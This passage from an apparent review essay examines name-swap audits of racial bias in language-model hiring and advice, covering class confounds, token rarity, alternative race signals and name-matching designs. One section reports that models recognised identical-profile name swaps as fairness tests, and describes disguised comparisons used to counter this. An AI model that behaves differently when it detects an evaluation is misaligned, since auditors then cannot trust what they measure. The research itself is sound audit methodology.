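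In the last row, the model prefers Black-coded names even though it marks down applicants who seem poor, because its preference for Black applicants outweighs the effect of class. If Llama-3.1-8B behaves this way, its 3.01-point gap understates its preference by race. A White applicant whose name suggests poverty would then face both disadvantages, and an audit with only typical White-coded names wouldn't reveal the combined effect.

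A model might instead favour applicants it associates with poverty, perhaps because its training encouraged sympathy for disadvantaged people. Suppose Black-coded names are again half a standard deviation lower in class, and the model's acceptance rate rises by four percentage points for each standard deviation lower in class. The model would then favour Black-coded names by two points even if it ignored race. An audit that had not measured or matched class would report this as a racial preference.

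The same uncertainty affects comparisons between model generations. Gao and colleagues used the same names for every model, so different names can't explain the change in the gap from +2.12 points in GPT-3.5-turbo to −0.61 in GPT-4o-mini. But the newer model could be responding differently to race, class or both. The names might differ by, for example, half a standard deviation in perceived class. Class alone could then account for the change if each standard deviation of higher class added 4.2 points in GPT-3.5-turbo and subtracted 1.2 in GPT-4o-mini. There is no evidence that this happened, but the audit can't rule it out.

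Two audits of the same model could reach opposite conclusions because they used different names. Suppose the model favours Black applicants by one point and adds two points for each standard deviation of class. If the White-coded names signal a class 0.2 standard deviations higher than the Black-coded names do, the model would favour the Black-coded names by 0.6 points. If the class gap is a full standard deviation, it would favour the White-coded names by one point.

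### Other reasons for the conflict

Model generation explains only some of the disagreement. GPT-3.5 favoured minority names in Gaebler's audit and White-coded names in Gao's. OpenAI released several versions of GPT-3.5, so the two teams may have tested different ones. They also used different names, jobs and application materials, and one asked for a rating while the other asked for a yes or no. Any of these differences could have affected which group the model favoured. Tamkin's team had also found favouritism towards minorities by the end of 2023, before any of the newer models in Gao's table.

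Results for the newer models agree better. GPT-4o-mini leaned towards Black-coded names both in Gao's audit and when it scored résumés in *Bias in the Tails*, although the two used different names. Qwen3.5-397B also leaned that way, significantly in Gao's audit and very slightly in Vohra and Ravikiran's ratings. Llama-3.1-8B favoured Black-coded names in Gao's audit and gave White men's names its lowest average score in Morla's, but those two audits share many names. The weak preference for Black-coded names in these models is therefore unlikely to come entirely from the 2004 list. However, the Black-coded and White-coded names could still differ in class in the same way in every list.

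The format of the question is another possible explanation. In *FairFund-Bench* (2026), a study of charitable aid, Lukk found that models favoured minority claimants when rating appeals one at a time but penalised some of them when ranking appeals side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran tested for the same reversal in hiring and found no sign of it. But they let models give candidates equal ranks, whereas earlier audits often forced a strict order, so part of the reversal may depend on forcing the model to choose.

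The order of the candidates can affect side-by-side comparisons. In Vohra and Ravikiran's rankings, the candidate listed first gained 0.11 places on average, which was at least comparable to the largest demographic effect they measured. They rotated the names, which kept this from biasing their racial comparison. If an audit listed White-coded names first more often, a preference for the first candidate could look like a preference for White applicants.

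Small changes in wording seem less important. Gaebler and colleagues made four new versions of their instructions by having GPT-4 translate them into another language and back, and the estimated effects changed only modestly. Vohra and Ravikiran found a penalty of 0.32 rating points for Black-coded names under one reworded instruction, but it came from an error in how they had assigned names to applications. In that part of the experiment, the applications with Black-coded names were weaker, with an average rating of 2.96 under the original wording, compared with 3.39 for those with White-coded names. The effect disappeared when they compared the same applications.

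Larger changes to the prompt or settings could matter more. Karvonen and Marks (2025) found in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* that anti-bias instructions stopped working once the prompt included realistic details. Reasoning before answering may also matter. When Vohra and Ravikiran turned reasoning on for two models, the models' average advantage for Black-coded names fell from 0.075 rating points to 0.009. The test was small, but employers may use models with reasoning on, and several auditors turned it off where they could.

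The mix of strong and weak applicants also affects the size of a gap, because a name can change a yes-or-no decision only if the decision is close. In Morla's hiring test, Claude Haiku advanced 99.3% of the candidates designed to be clearly suitable, 50.7% of the borderline ones and 0.2% of the clearly unsuitable ones. Ten of the 24 profiles in that test were borderline. If a Black-coded name raised the acceptance rate by five points for borderline candidates and had no effect on the others, the overall gap would be 2.1 points. The same model would show a gap of five points if every profile were borderline.

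## What a name signals to a language model

The class associations people have with names matter to an audit only if the model has similar associations and they affect its decisions. Researchers have tested these two conditions separately. Models can often infer a person's class from a name, but there is little sign so far that this affects their decisions. Models may also respond to features of a name that have no social meaning, such as how often it appeared in their training text.

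### What models infer when asked

Morla and colleagues showed each of the 30 names in their benchmark, without a candidate profile, to ten volunteers and four models, and asked them to judge what race, gender and social status the name suggested and how familiar it was. Two were commercial models from the same company, and the other two were versions of Llama and Qwen that anyone can download.

| What the name suggested | Ten volunteers | Models |
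|---|---|---|
| The intended race | 100% | 100% in all four |
| Lower status, for Black-coded names | 56% | 0% to 93% |
| Lower status, for White-coded names | 0% | 0% in all four |
| Foreign birth, for Hispanic-coded names | 95% | 70% (Llama), 100% (Qwen) |

The researchers recruited the volunteers themselves, so the human figures are only a rough guide.

No model misjudged the race of any name, but audit lists consist of names that are easy to recognise, and models do worse with the names of ordinary people. In *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records*, Dasanaike (2026) had six models classify 10,000 Florida voters, 2,500 from each of four racial groups, by full name and county. The answers could be checked because Florida voters state their race when they register. Gemini 3 Flash identified 81.7% of the Black voters, GPT-4o 72.2% and GPT-4.1-mini 48.9%.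 The best models still do better than the usual statistical method, which combines names with data on where people live. A later paper, *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (Dasanaike, 2026), reports that their accuracy on American voter files reached up to 83.8%, compared with 78.0% for that method.

An audit that uses only easily recognised names may therefore overstate how much a model's racial preference affects Black applicants in general. Suppose a model accepts applicants it classifies as Black three percentage points more often than others. An audit with names like Lakisha and Jamal would find the full three-point advantage. But if the model classified only 48.9% of Black applicants as Black, as GPT-4.1-mini did in Florida, and never classified a White applicant as Black, Black applicants' average advantage would be about 1.5 points.

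Models differ much more in the class they assign to Black-coded names. One of Morla's four models rated these names lower in status in 93% of its answers, far more often than the volunteers did, while Qwen never did. The wording of the question probably matters too. *Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) asked several older models for people's socioeconomic status. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave a lower-class answer 12% of the time for Black people and 4% for White people. It also gave upper-class answers more often for Asian names than for any others. Similarly, Americans in surveys rate Asian-coded names slightly above White-coded ones on education.

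Even older models linked names with wealth. *Understanding Intrinsic Socioeconomic Biases in Large Language Models* (Arzaghi, Carichon and Farnadi, 2024) tested whether BERT, GPT-2, Falcon and Llama 2 were more likely to complete sentences about people's finances with a word for "rich" or a word for "poor". The result depended partly on the race and gender that a name suggested.

Hispanic-coded names signal foreign birth, which the other names mostly don't. Llama and Qwen read at most 10% of the Black-coded and White-coded names as foreign-born. Morla and colleagues therefore don't interpret any of their results for Hispanic-coded names as an effect of race.

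Asking a model what a name suggests is a sensible check, because the model's associations are the ones that matter in an audit, but it is partly circular, as Morla and colleagues acknowledge. A stereotype the model has absorbed about a name can shape both its description of the name and its score for a candidate with that name, so the description isn't independent evidence that the name signals what the researchers intended. Lakisha and Jamal are also famous from the 2004 experiment, and a model may have learned from discussions of that study that critics think these names suggest poverty. It could then repeat the criticism when asked about the names, even if they had no such effect on its scores. The human panel avoids this circularity, but it measures people's impressions rather than the model's.

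### Whether a class signal reaches the decision

*Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) measured both what models infer from a name and how they treat a candidate who has it. The study used Chilean surnames because research on more than four million residents of Santiago had found that high-status surnames cluster in elite neighbourhoods. Abdullah X chose ten elite surnames, ten common ones and ten rare ones. Elite surnames are often unusual, so the rare ones helped show whether models were responding to status or just to an unfamiliar name.

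To measure the association, Abdullah X had eight models guess from a surname alone how prestigious a person's university was and what type of secondary school they attended. The models divided 100 probability points among options ranked by status. To measure decisions, Abdullah X created 192 profiles of applicants for academic places, jobs, research fellowships or legal aid, and had the models score each profile with an elite surname, with a common surname and with no name. The study collected 8,256 responses in all.

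In the table, a positive number means that elite surnames got more high-status points, or higher scores, than common surnames did.

| Model | Association, in probability points | Effect on scores, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | +62.1 | 0.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +53.6 | 0.00 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | +41.8 | 0.00 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | +40.8 | −0.05 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | +36.9 | +0.03 |
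| DeepSeek V3.2 | +10.0 | −0.02 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | +7.0 | +0.10 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | +6.0 | −0.03 |

The association was statistically significant in every model except GPT-5.4 Nano. All eight models also gave elite surnames significantly more high-status points than rare ones, so the unfamiliarity of elite surnames doesn't explain the result.

The same surnames barely changed the scores. An effect can fail to reach significance just because a study is too small, so Abdullah X chose a margin of 0.10 standard deviations in advance and tested whether each effect lay within it. The test showed this for five models, including the three with the strongest associations. The estimates for the two GPT-5.4 models were too imprecise to show it. Only Llama 4 Maverick significantly favoured elite surnames. Its estimated effect was just below the margin, but the range of uncertainty extended beyond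 it.

Abdullah X also ran the association test with an option to answer that a surname was not enough to go on. Four models gave that answer every time, including Qwen 3.7 Max, which had assigned elite surnames 36.9 more points when it had to choose. The Qwen model in Morla's panel never called a Black-coded name lower in status, but it may likewise have learned an association that its answers didn't reveal.

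Across the eight models, the correlation between the strength of the association and the effect on scores was 0.20, with a p-value of 0.63. This is weak evidence that the two are unrelated, because with only eight models the 95% range for the correlation runs from about −0.6 to +0.8. The effects on scores were also so small that most of the variation between models could be noise, which leaves little for the association to predict. Abdullah X found a correlation of 0.07 across 80 combinations of model and surname pair, but the same problem applies. The results for Gemini 3.6 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 are more persuasive, because each had a very strong association and an effect on scores close to zero.

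The task may have given the models little opportunity to use a surname. Each profile contained four kinds of relevant evidence, and the main prompts stated how much weight each should get, so a model could calculate the score almost mechanically. Gemini 3.6 Flash's scores differed from the formula's by only 1.4 points on average. An ordinary résumé comes with no formula, and the reader has to decide what a gap in employment or a vague job title means. Abdullah X also tested prompts without the weights and found no reliable effect of elite surnames after correcting for multiple tests, but the profiles still presented the evidence in the same organised form.

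Chilean surnames can signal class without the racial contrast in American audits, which makes them useful but limits the comparison. The study compared elite surnames with ordinary ones, whereas the concern about Black-coded names is that they suggest poverty. A model could give elite surnames no advantage and still mark down applicants who seem poor. It could also respond to class differently when the name signals race too.

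The margin of 0.10 standard deviations is also wide compared with the racial gaps in recent audits. If a model's ratings on a five-point scale had a standard deviation of one point, the margin would be 0.1 points, about twice the advantage that Vohra and Ravikiran found for Black-coded names. A class effect too small to matter in the Chilean study could therefore still account for part of a racial gap. Abdullah X had planned to repeat some requests and test an English version, but cancelled both because spending had reached $7.10, above the preset limit of $6.75.

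A study of Indian surnames also found that models' associations differed from their decisions. In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) had four open-weight models invent names for people in various occupations. On average, only 8% to 11% of the names had surnames from India's Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes, historically disadvantaged groups that make up about 29% of the population. But when the researchers put such surnames on résumés, the scores did not differ significantly. Some pairs of surnames got very different scores on the same résumé, but the differences went in both directions.

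Roy and colleagues then tested 400 White, Black, Hispanic, Asian and South Asian first names, and compared the scores for every pairing of race and gender. Nemotron-3-Ultra had 29 significant comparisons, and the other three models had none. For one surgeon's résumé, Nemotron gave a median score of 78 with Hispanic men's names and 85 with South Asian women's names. The lack of an average effect in most models therefore doesn't guarantee that another model will have none, so an employer would need to test the particular model it uses.

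### Rare names and tokens

Names also differ in how language models process them as text. A program first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and the model has a learned list of numbers for each token. One common way to build the vocabulary is to start with single characters and repeatedly join the two neighbouring pieces that occur together most often in a large sample of text, until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size. Common names therefore end up as single tokens, while rare ones remain in pieces.

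This can separate names by race because many distinctively Black names are rare in the training text. A name used mainly by a minority comes from a smaller group of people, who may also be written about less. Wolfe and Caliskan (2021), in *Low Frequency Names Exhibit Bias and Overfitting in Contextualizing Language Models*, counted 3,757 American first names in copies of the text used to train four early models. The table shows their figures for Wikipedia, which was part of BERT's training text, and for BERT's vocabulary.

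| First names | Median mentions in Wikipedia | Kept as one token by BERT |
|---|---|---|
| White men's | 28,455 | 61.9% |
| Black men's | 21,857 | 56.3% |
| White women's | 5,968 | 30.8% |
| Black women's | 1,566 | 8.1% |

The racial difference was large for women's names but small for men's, and the gap between men and women was larger than the gap between Black and White men. An audit of BERT that used these names to compare White men with Black women would therefore have compared mostly whole names with mostly split ones, but an audit comparing White men with Black men would not have.

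A split name could change a model's answer in at least two ways. The whole name appears less often in the training data, so the model has had less chance to learn how people with that name differ. The model may also pick up associations from the pieces, which can occur in other names. Wolfe and Caliskan found that models' internal representations of rare names varied less from one sentence to another, and argued that the models had relied too heavily on the few contexts in which those names appeared in training. Part of their evidence came from a faulty calculation, and in *Erratum to 2021.emnlp-main.41* (2022), Wolfe reported that the correlation between a name's frequency and how much the model transformed it was no longer significant after correction. The erratum doesn't affect the counts in the table.

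In *Nichelle and Nancy*, An and Rudinger (2023) tested whether the number of tokens in a name affects a model's answers separately from race. They gave BERT multiple-choice questions about everyday social situations, in which the right answer shouldn't depend on anyone's name. For each of 686 names, they recorded which words in the wrong answers tended to mislead the model. They then checked whether these error patterns could distinguish groups of names.

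The patterns distinguished Black from White names even when the names had the same gender and number of tokens, and whole names from split ones when race and gender were the same. Most of these comparisons sorted the names almost perfectly, where guessing would have been right half the time. The results were weaker for two other models, RoBERTa and GPT-2. An and Rudinger did not also match the names on frequency, so the apparent effect of splitting could come from rarity. *Examining the Causal Effect of First Names on Language Models* (2023) found some evidence for this in a version of GPT-2, whose answers differed between rare and common names.

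More recent evidence also suggests that a name's rarity matters more than whether it is split into several tokens. Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026), in *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, collected 300,000 responses in which a model chose the better of two first names to complete a sentence, such as one about filling out a tax return. The models tended to choose the more popular name, and the number of tokens made no visible difference. However, Bhetwal and colleagues judged the effect of tokens from a graph and left the number of tokens out of their statistical model. They also tested small models from 2024, so the result may not hold for the larger models employers can use now. Many current models have much larger vocabularies than BERT, so they should split fewer names.

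None of these token experiments involved hiring. The rare Chilean surnames provide a limited test of whether a name's rarity affects newer models' decisions. After correction, Qwen 3.7 Max was the only model whose scores changed significantly when a name of any kind appeared. Its scores fell by 2.7 points with elite surnames, 3.3 with common ones and 5.8 with rare ones, compared with the same profiles without names. The larger drop for rare surnames could be a response to rarity, but the estimate came from fewer profiles and was too imprecise to show that the drop differed from those for the other surnames.

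Some common names pose a different problem because models associate them with a famous person. *You are grounded!* (2020) tested how early models completed sentences that began with a name followed by "is a". Donald, Hillary and Bernie were among the names that drew the most negative completions from versions of GPT-2. A White-coded name with an unpopular namesake could lower the average for White applicants in an audit, although the cause would be neither race nor class.

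### Names that are hard to pronounce

People may judge an applicant less favourably because a name is hard to say. Morla and colleagues considered whether a similar effect could explain why White men's names scored lowest in their significant hiring results. They had expected to rule this out easily, because they assumed that White-coded names would be the easiest to pronounce. But their ten volunteers rated Black-coded names easiest on average (4.89), even though these had the most syllables, followed by Hispanic-coded names (4.74) and White-coded names (4.60). White men's names averaged 4.54, compared with 4.78 for the other five groups.

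The hardest name was Geoffrey Schroeder, rated 3.1. The researchers removed both names with that surname, the other being Allison Schroeder at 3.7, and recalculated the four significant results. Three kept the same direction, with the effect growing in two and shrinking in one. If difficult names had caused the effect, it should generally have shrunk. The evidence against that explanation is weak, however, because the test removed only one surname and left in Guadalupe Hernandez, the second hardest name at 3.4.

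There is also less reason to expect a name's difficulty of pronunciation to affect a model. A recruiter may hesitate over a name or worry about saying it wrongly at an interview, but a text model never has to pronounce it. The model could respond only to features that accompany difficulty, such as an unusual spelling, or to human reactions it has learned from text. For a model, it is probably better to measure how rare a name is in the training text than how easy it is to pronounce.

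### Which confounds carry over from people to models

Models resemble people most clearly in associating names with foreign birth, since the models Morla tested linked it to Hispanic-coded names about as readily as people did. They resemble people less consistently in how familiar they rate names. Morla's volunteers rated the familiarity of Black-coded names at 3.01 out of 5, compared with 3.95 for White-coded names. The two commercial models rated Black-coded names even lower, at 2.37 and 2.87, while Llama and Qwen rated every group near the middle of the scale.

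A name is likely to signal age to a model too. Four of the five models that Bhetwal and colleagues analysed were more likely to choose a name popular in the 1980s than one popular in the 2010s. This isn't necessarily a bias, because many of the sentences described adults, for example saving for retirement or attending a twentieth school reunion. But it shows that models can use the age a name suggests, which matters for audits because the White-coded names from 2004 seem older than the Black-coded ones.

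Class is probably a weaker confound for models than for people, at least when an application presents its evidence clearly. Models can link names to class, but the Chilean and Indian studies found little effect on average scores. The Chilean results also give little support to the idea that models favour Black-coded names out of sympathy for applicants who seem poor. If they did, they should have scored common surnames higher than elite ones. The two GPT-5.4 models did so slightly, but by no more than chance could explain, and Llama 4 Maverick tended to score elite surnames higher. The main gap in the evidence is that neither study varied the class signal among Black-coded names, the names at issue in American audits.

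The number of tokens in a name is a confound in audits of language models but not of human readers, and it is awkward to control because models split names differently. BERT keeps "Nancy" whole, while GPT-2 splits it into "N" and "ancy". A list of Black-coded and White-coded names matched on token count for one model may therefore be unmatched for another, so auditors who want to rule out token count as an explanation have to recheck the list for each model they test.

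## Names compared with other ways of signalling race

Besides a name, an applicant can reveal race through a direct statement, a dialect, or the colleges and organisations on a résumé. If a name-swap audit measures how a model responds to race, changing these other signals should produce the same result. They suggest different things about class and character than a name does, so matching results would be good evidence that race explains a gap, but in the largest comparison so far, the results often differed from one signal to another.

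### Four signals tested on the same questions

*Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo2-7B and GPT-5.2 on 14.8 million prompts. Each prompt asked whether to see a doctor about a symptom, what salary to request for a job, or whether an employer or someone else was breaking the law. The models had to reply with "yes", "no" or a dollar figure. The researchers chose questions whose right answer doesn't depend on the asker's race or gender.

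The researchers signalled race in four ways. In some prompts, a line written in the style of a chatbot's memory gave the user's first name, taken from one of three published lists. In others, the line stated that the user was, for example, a Black male. A third set placed the question after an earlier conversation between a chatbot and a real Black or White American. In the fourth, a model translated the question into African American Vernacular English ("I done had unexplained weight loss for two days"), and a native speaker checked the translations.

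For each question, Tonneau and colleagues calculated how far a signal shifted a model's average answer from the one it gave with no signal. They then correlated the shifts from different signals across questions. A correlation near 1 means that two signals changed the answers to the same questions in much the same way.

| Signals compared, for the same racial group | Average correlation |
|---|---|
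| Names from different lists | 0.99 |
| Conversations from different sources | 0.92 |
| Names and explicit labels | 0.84 |
| Earlier conversations and other signals | About 0.7 |
| Dialect and other signals | 0.49 |

The correlation of 0.99 between name lists is not strong support for name-swap audits, because Black-coded and White-coded names also had a correlation of about 0.99 with each other. Most of the shift must therefore come from adding a name at all, whatever race it signals. For example, if adding any name shifted a model's answers with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points across questions, and race added a further shift with a standard deviation of 2 points, two lists would have a correlation of 0.99 (400 ÷ 404) even if their racial effects were unrelated.

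The names in the lists support this reading. One list's White-coded names include Bill, Karen and Todd, while another's include Shlomo, Stavros and Bjorn, which suggest religion or foreign birth as well as race. If the models had reacted strongly to what the names conveyed, lists this different should not have produced such similar results.

Even if the results from all three lists of names agreed on a racial gap, the cause could be a difference in perceived class that the lists share. All three supplied the names most strongly associated with each group, and the most recognisable Black-coded names tend to be given by less educated mothers.

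The 0.84 correlation between names and labels may also be partly due to format, since both appeared in the same kind of memory line, while dialect changed the question itself. Across all the signals, answers for Black and White users correlated at 0.98 when race was signalled in the same way, compared with 0.66 for users of the same racial group when it was signalled in different ways.

### When the direction changes

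Tonneau and colleagues measured bias by dividing the average answer for Black users by the average for White users, for each signal in nine combinations of model and task. In eight of the nine combinations, at least two signals gave ratios on opposite sides of parity, with 95% ranges that did not overlap. An audit that used only one signal would have differed from the prevailing verdict 32.4% of the time. Results from names rarely differed from it, but the three name lists were among the signals that determined it.

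Some of these reversals are slight. For GPT-5.2's salary advice, the ratios ran from 0.999 to 1.018, so one signal showed almost no racial difference and another showed a small advantage for Black users. The same model's legal advice reversed more clearly, with ratios from 0.959 to 1.024. If a third of the model's answers were "yes", Black users would get between 1.4 percentage points fewer and 0.8 points more "yes" answers, depending on the signal. Many racial gaps in hiring audits are of similar size.

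The choice of signal affected the answers more than race did. In a smaller set of repeated runs, GPT-5.2's average recommended salary varied from $81,700 to $93,600 depending on the signal, while its largest difference between races was under 2%, or about $1,600. Repeating the same prompts changed the averages far less, so noise doesn't explain the difference between signals.

None of these tasks was a hiring decision. Even in the salary questions, the model was helping the person whose race it might infer, whereas a screening model evaluates that person for an employer. The experiment shows that different signals of race can lead to different results, but not how much the results would differ for the same job applicant.

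### Two explanations for the disagreement

One explanation is that some signals convey race much better than others. The researchers gave the models the same prompts and asked them to classify the user as Black, White or unknown. The table gives the share of Black-signalled prompts for which each model answered "Black". Its last column shows how much each signal raised or lowered the text's reading level, in US school grades, from an average of about six.

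| Signal | Llama-3.1-8B | OLMo2-7B | GPT-5.2 | Change in reading level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit label | 99.4% | 65.1% | 99.3% | +1.6 |
| Dialect | 14.5% | 0% | 9.7% | −0.7 |
| First names | 4.7% to 11.2% | 0% | 8.6% to 35.6% | +1.1 to +1.3 |
| Earlier conversations | 0.1% to 1.7% | 0% | 0.2% | +4.5 to +5.1 |

The figures for names are surprisingly low, given that the models in Morla's panel identified the intended race every time. But Morla's team asked directly about full names, while Tonneau's team gave only a first name in a prompt about something else. Llama and OLMo also guessed White for nearly every prompt that had no racial signal. Weak recognition could be why names produced almost no racial difference in this experiment.

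The other explanation is that each signal changes the text in ways unrelated to race. OLMo's dialect results are the clearest example. The model never inferred from dialect that a user was Black, but it recommended salaries about 8% lower for questions in African American Vernacular English than for questions in standard English. It may have responded to the grammar or the informal tone, though a model's answers about a user's race may not reveal everything that influences its advice.

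Tonneau and colleagues used regressions to try to separate the two explanations. Reading level predicted the answers in all nine combinations of model and task, and the race the model inferred did so in seven. For example, GPT-5.2 recommended about $1,240 more when it inferred that the user was Black rather than White, with the intended race and the reading level held constant. However, most of the prompts in which GPT-5.2 inferred a Black user probably had an explicit label, so part of this difference could be a response to the label's wording.

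### What explicit labels gain and lose

An explicit race label removes the class signal of a particular name. Labelling an applicant only as Black, for example, avoids the difference in class signal between DaQuan and Jabari. The model may still associate Black applicants with being poorer on average.

Labels also draw attention to race. Developers train models to be careful about protected characteristics, and Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, warn that a label may prompt a guarded answer as a result. Suppose a model accepts Black applicants three percentage points less often when it infers race from a name, but mentioning race in the prompt raises their acceptance rate by three points. An audit with labels would find no gap, but an employer whose résumés contained only names would have a three-point gap.

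Young and Matthews tested for this kind of hidden bias in medicine. They gave models descriptions of patients in pain that either stated the patient's race and sex or gave only a name, such as Greg Baker or Lakisha Washington. Across 24 configurations of 17 models, none of 1,386 comparisons with White men was statistically significant after correction, so using names did not reveal a bias that explicit labels had hidden. The evidence against bias is stronger for pain ratings than for treatment, because the first part of the study could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points in opioid decisions.

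Stating a candidate's race explicitly doesn't always prevent biased ratings. In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026) had six small models play a recruiter and rate from 1 to 10 how strongly they would recommend a job to candidates whose profiles stated their race. Each job had two advertisements, one that welcomed applicants from under-represented backgrounds and one that asked for a "seamless cultural fit" and a polished style. The "cultural fit" wording lowered the scores of non-White candidates, with effect sizes of 0.65 to 0.76 on a measure that reaches 1 when two sets of scores don't overlap.

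A further experiment traced the bias mainly to the stated label, so it is uncertain whether the same advertisements would disadvantage candidates identified only by name. The welcoming advertisements also gave the models a reason to favour candidates with certain labels, so part of the difference between the two versions could reflect models following the advertisement. Audits need to test labels and job descriptions together, because a label that has little effect under one description may have a large effect under another.

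*Automating inequality?*, a study of gender bias in hiring that researchers at Bocconi University published in *PNAS* in November 2026, had six models write 35,280 résumés for 98 occupations and then tested how models screened applicants. The team had registered the plan in 2024 as *Generative AI and Labor Market Discrimination*. A name and an explicit statement of gender did not always produce the same pattern, according to Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026). Although the study concerns gender, it gives reason to doubt that names and labels are interchangeable in audits of race.

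The Bocconi study also shows that the wording of a prompt can affect scores more than the bias under test. In SMC España's *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026), Carlos Carrasco Farré of Toulouse Business School puts the gender gap in scores at about 2.7% in the most segregated occupations. Asking the models to favour women changed the scores by more than 20%, while asking them to be neutral had almost no effect. A model trained to avoid discrimination might also treat a race label as a hint about how to score a candidate, even though the label isn't an instruction.

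Résumés also seldom state an applicant's race, so using names in an audit shows how a model behaves with the information employers are likely to give it. An explicit label can show how the model behaves when the applicant's race is stated.

### Dialect and earlier conversations

Dialect first drew wide attention as a signal in 2024, when Hofmann and colleagues reported in *Nature* that language models assigned less prestigious jobs to speakers of African American English, even though the text never mentioned race. The models' responses were more favourable when race was stated openly. Those models are now old. The study is also not fully independent of Tonneau's paper, on which Hofmann is a senior author. But the earlier result explains why auditors worry that testing with racial labels alone could miss a bias.

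A difference in how a model treats two dialects is hard to attribute to race, because dialect also conveys class, region and formality. A model that marked down informal English from anyone would disadvantage speakers of African American Vernacular English even if it ignored race. Tonneau and colleagues compared the dialect with standard English, which is more formal and doesn't clearly identify the writer as White. They point out that a dialect associated with White speakers would also signal region or class. An auditor could still include such a dialect to see whether a model penalises non-standard English generally.

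Dialect also works poorly as a signal of race in most résumés, because they contain little continuous prose. It matters more when a model reads cover letters or interview transcripts, as in Gaebler's audit, where an applicant's own speech could affect the score regardless of the name the researchers assigned.

Earlier conversations add the most material besides the signal of race. In Tonneau's experiment, they lengthened the average prompt from 42 words to between 182 and 288, and made its tone more positive and polite. They also covered different topics, from jazz to credit card debt. Since the models almost never inferred that these users were Black, a gap between the two groups of conversations is more likely to reflect what people talked about than their race. Earlier conversations could matter when a chatbot helps someone write an application, but a screening model would not normally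 see them.

### Colleges, organisations and hobbies

Résumés often list colleges and organisations, so these are more natural signals of race than labels, but they also convey other information. A historically Black college has its own reputation, location and admission standards. Researchers could compare it with a college of similar rank, but a reader might not know the ranking or might disagree with it. If the model then preferred the other college, the cause could be perceived prestige rather than race.

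Membership of a Black student or professional association can suggest leadership and commitment as well as race, but some readers may take it as a sign of political activism. An employer who dislikes activism might reject a White applicant from a campaign group for the same reason. If the other résumé lists no organisation, the two applicants also differ in how many activities they have.

Hobbies can signal class even when they reveal little about race, so they are more useful for testing a model's response to class than for signalling race. Kitahara and Yamaguchi based their advertisements on research by the sociologist Lauren Rivera, who found in 2012 that interviewers at elite firms favoured candidates who shared their leisure activities and style of self-presentation. Those preferences tended to help people from privileged backgrounds.

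Removing these details, or the name, doesn't necessarily hide an applicant's demographic identity. Young and Matthews cite research in which nine open-weight models could still detect it from the prose of résumés stripped of identifying details. In the Bocconi study, a classifier guessed the intended gender of an AI-written résumé correctly 81% of the time after the researchers deleted direct references to gender. The rest of a résumé can reinforce or contradict the signal in a name, which is another reason to use identical text under both names.

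### When a model recognises the test

A drawback of identical text is that it can reveal that the request is a test. The models that Vohra and Ravikiran tested rated identical profiles under different names as tied. When asked an open question about the request's purpose in a separate session, the models described it as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. When they had to choose from a list of purposes, they picked that one every time.

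The list probably suggested the answer in some cases. Models also chose that answer for 74% of the placebo sets, in which the candidates differed in quality but all had names from the same racial group. The 89% figure shows that the models could recognise the test when asked, but not that they were thinking about it when they ranked the candidates.

The models identified sets as fairness tests just as often when the applications differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, even though all four names in those sets signalled the same race and gender. They may have ranked the candidates equally because they recognised a test, or because a tie is the obvious answer for equal applications when the instructions allow ties. Every set of identical applications also looked like a test, so the experiment could not distinguish between these explanations.

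Swapping names on identical applications therefore reveals little about how a model would treat real applicants, whose applications almost always differ. A model might rank two copies equally but let a name decide between a candidate with more experience and one with a better degree. Requiring a strict order doesn't help much, because a model with nothing else to distinguish the candidates may favour whoever is listed first.

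Disguised comparisons, which Vohra and Ravikiran used for their estimates, avoid this problem by giving the candidates different qualifications and rotating the names among them. No single request looks like a comparison of names, but the average ranks show whether a name makes a difference. The models never tied all the candidates in a set, and in open answers they called only 2% of the sets fairness tests.

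Disguise reduces precision because differences in quality add noise to the ranks. With 150 sets, the margin of error on the difference between Black-coded and White-coded names in hiring was about 0.17 places. Vohra and Ravikiran needed 750 sets to reduce it to about 0.05.

There is some evidence that hiding the comparison can change the result. In Lukk's study of charitable aid, disparities were several times larger when the test was disguised. Vohra and Ravikiran could not check whether disguising the test also increases disparities in hiring, because their undisguised sets produced only ties.

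These findings apply less directly to audits that show a model one applicant at a time, as Gao's did, because the model has no second copy to compare. A thin, artificial profile could still look like a test, especially if it uses a name well known from past studies, such as Lakisha or Jamal. Fuller application materials and less famous names should make the request look more ordinary. They would not remove the class signal, though, because a name that suggests poverty does so whether or not the test is obvious.

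## Designs that separate race from class

Fuller application materials make an audit harder to spot, but they don't show whether a model is responding to race or to class. To find out, researchers have to vary one while holding the other constant. They can try to do this through the names, the rest of the résumé or the statistical analysis. With some language models, they can also alter how the model represents race internally.

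### Names matched on class

Researchers can use Black-coded and White-coded names that readers place in the same class. They collect ratings of many names, drop those that readers don't associate with the intended race, and pair each remaining Black-coded name with a White-coded name of the same perceived class. If the paired names also suggest the same age and other relevant traits, any remaining gap in how the model treats them is the effect of race among applicants who seem to belong to that class.

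Three databases offer ratings that researchers can use to choose names for these designs. Elder and Hayes's database gives the perceived race of 1,000 first names and 21 surnames. It also rates 336 of the first names on 26 traits. Those traits varied widely even among names of the same race and gender, so researchers have some room to choose.

Crabtree and colleagues collected about 74 ratings of race, income, education and citizenship for each of 600 full names. Researchers can search the names on a website, *Validated Names Selection*. The name most often read as Black was Lakisha Jackson (89.1% of respondents), and the name most often read as White was Thomas Wagner (93.1%). Crabtree and colleagues warn against simply choosing the most distinctive name from each group, because those names differ greatly in perceived education, income and citizenship.

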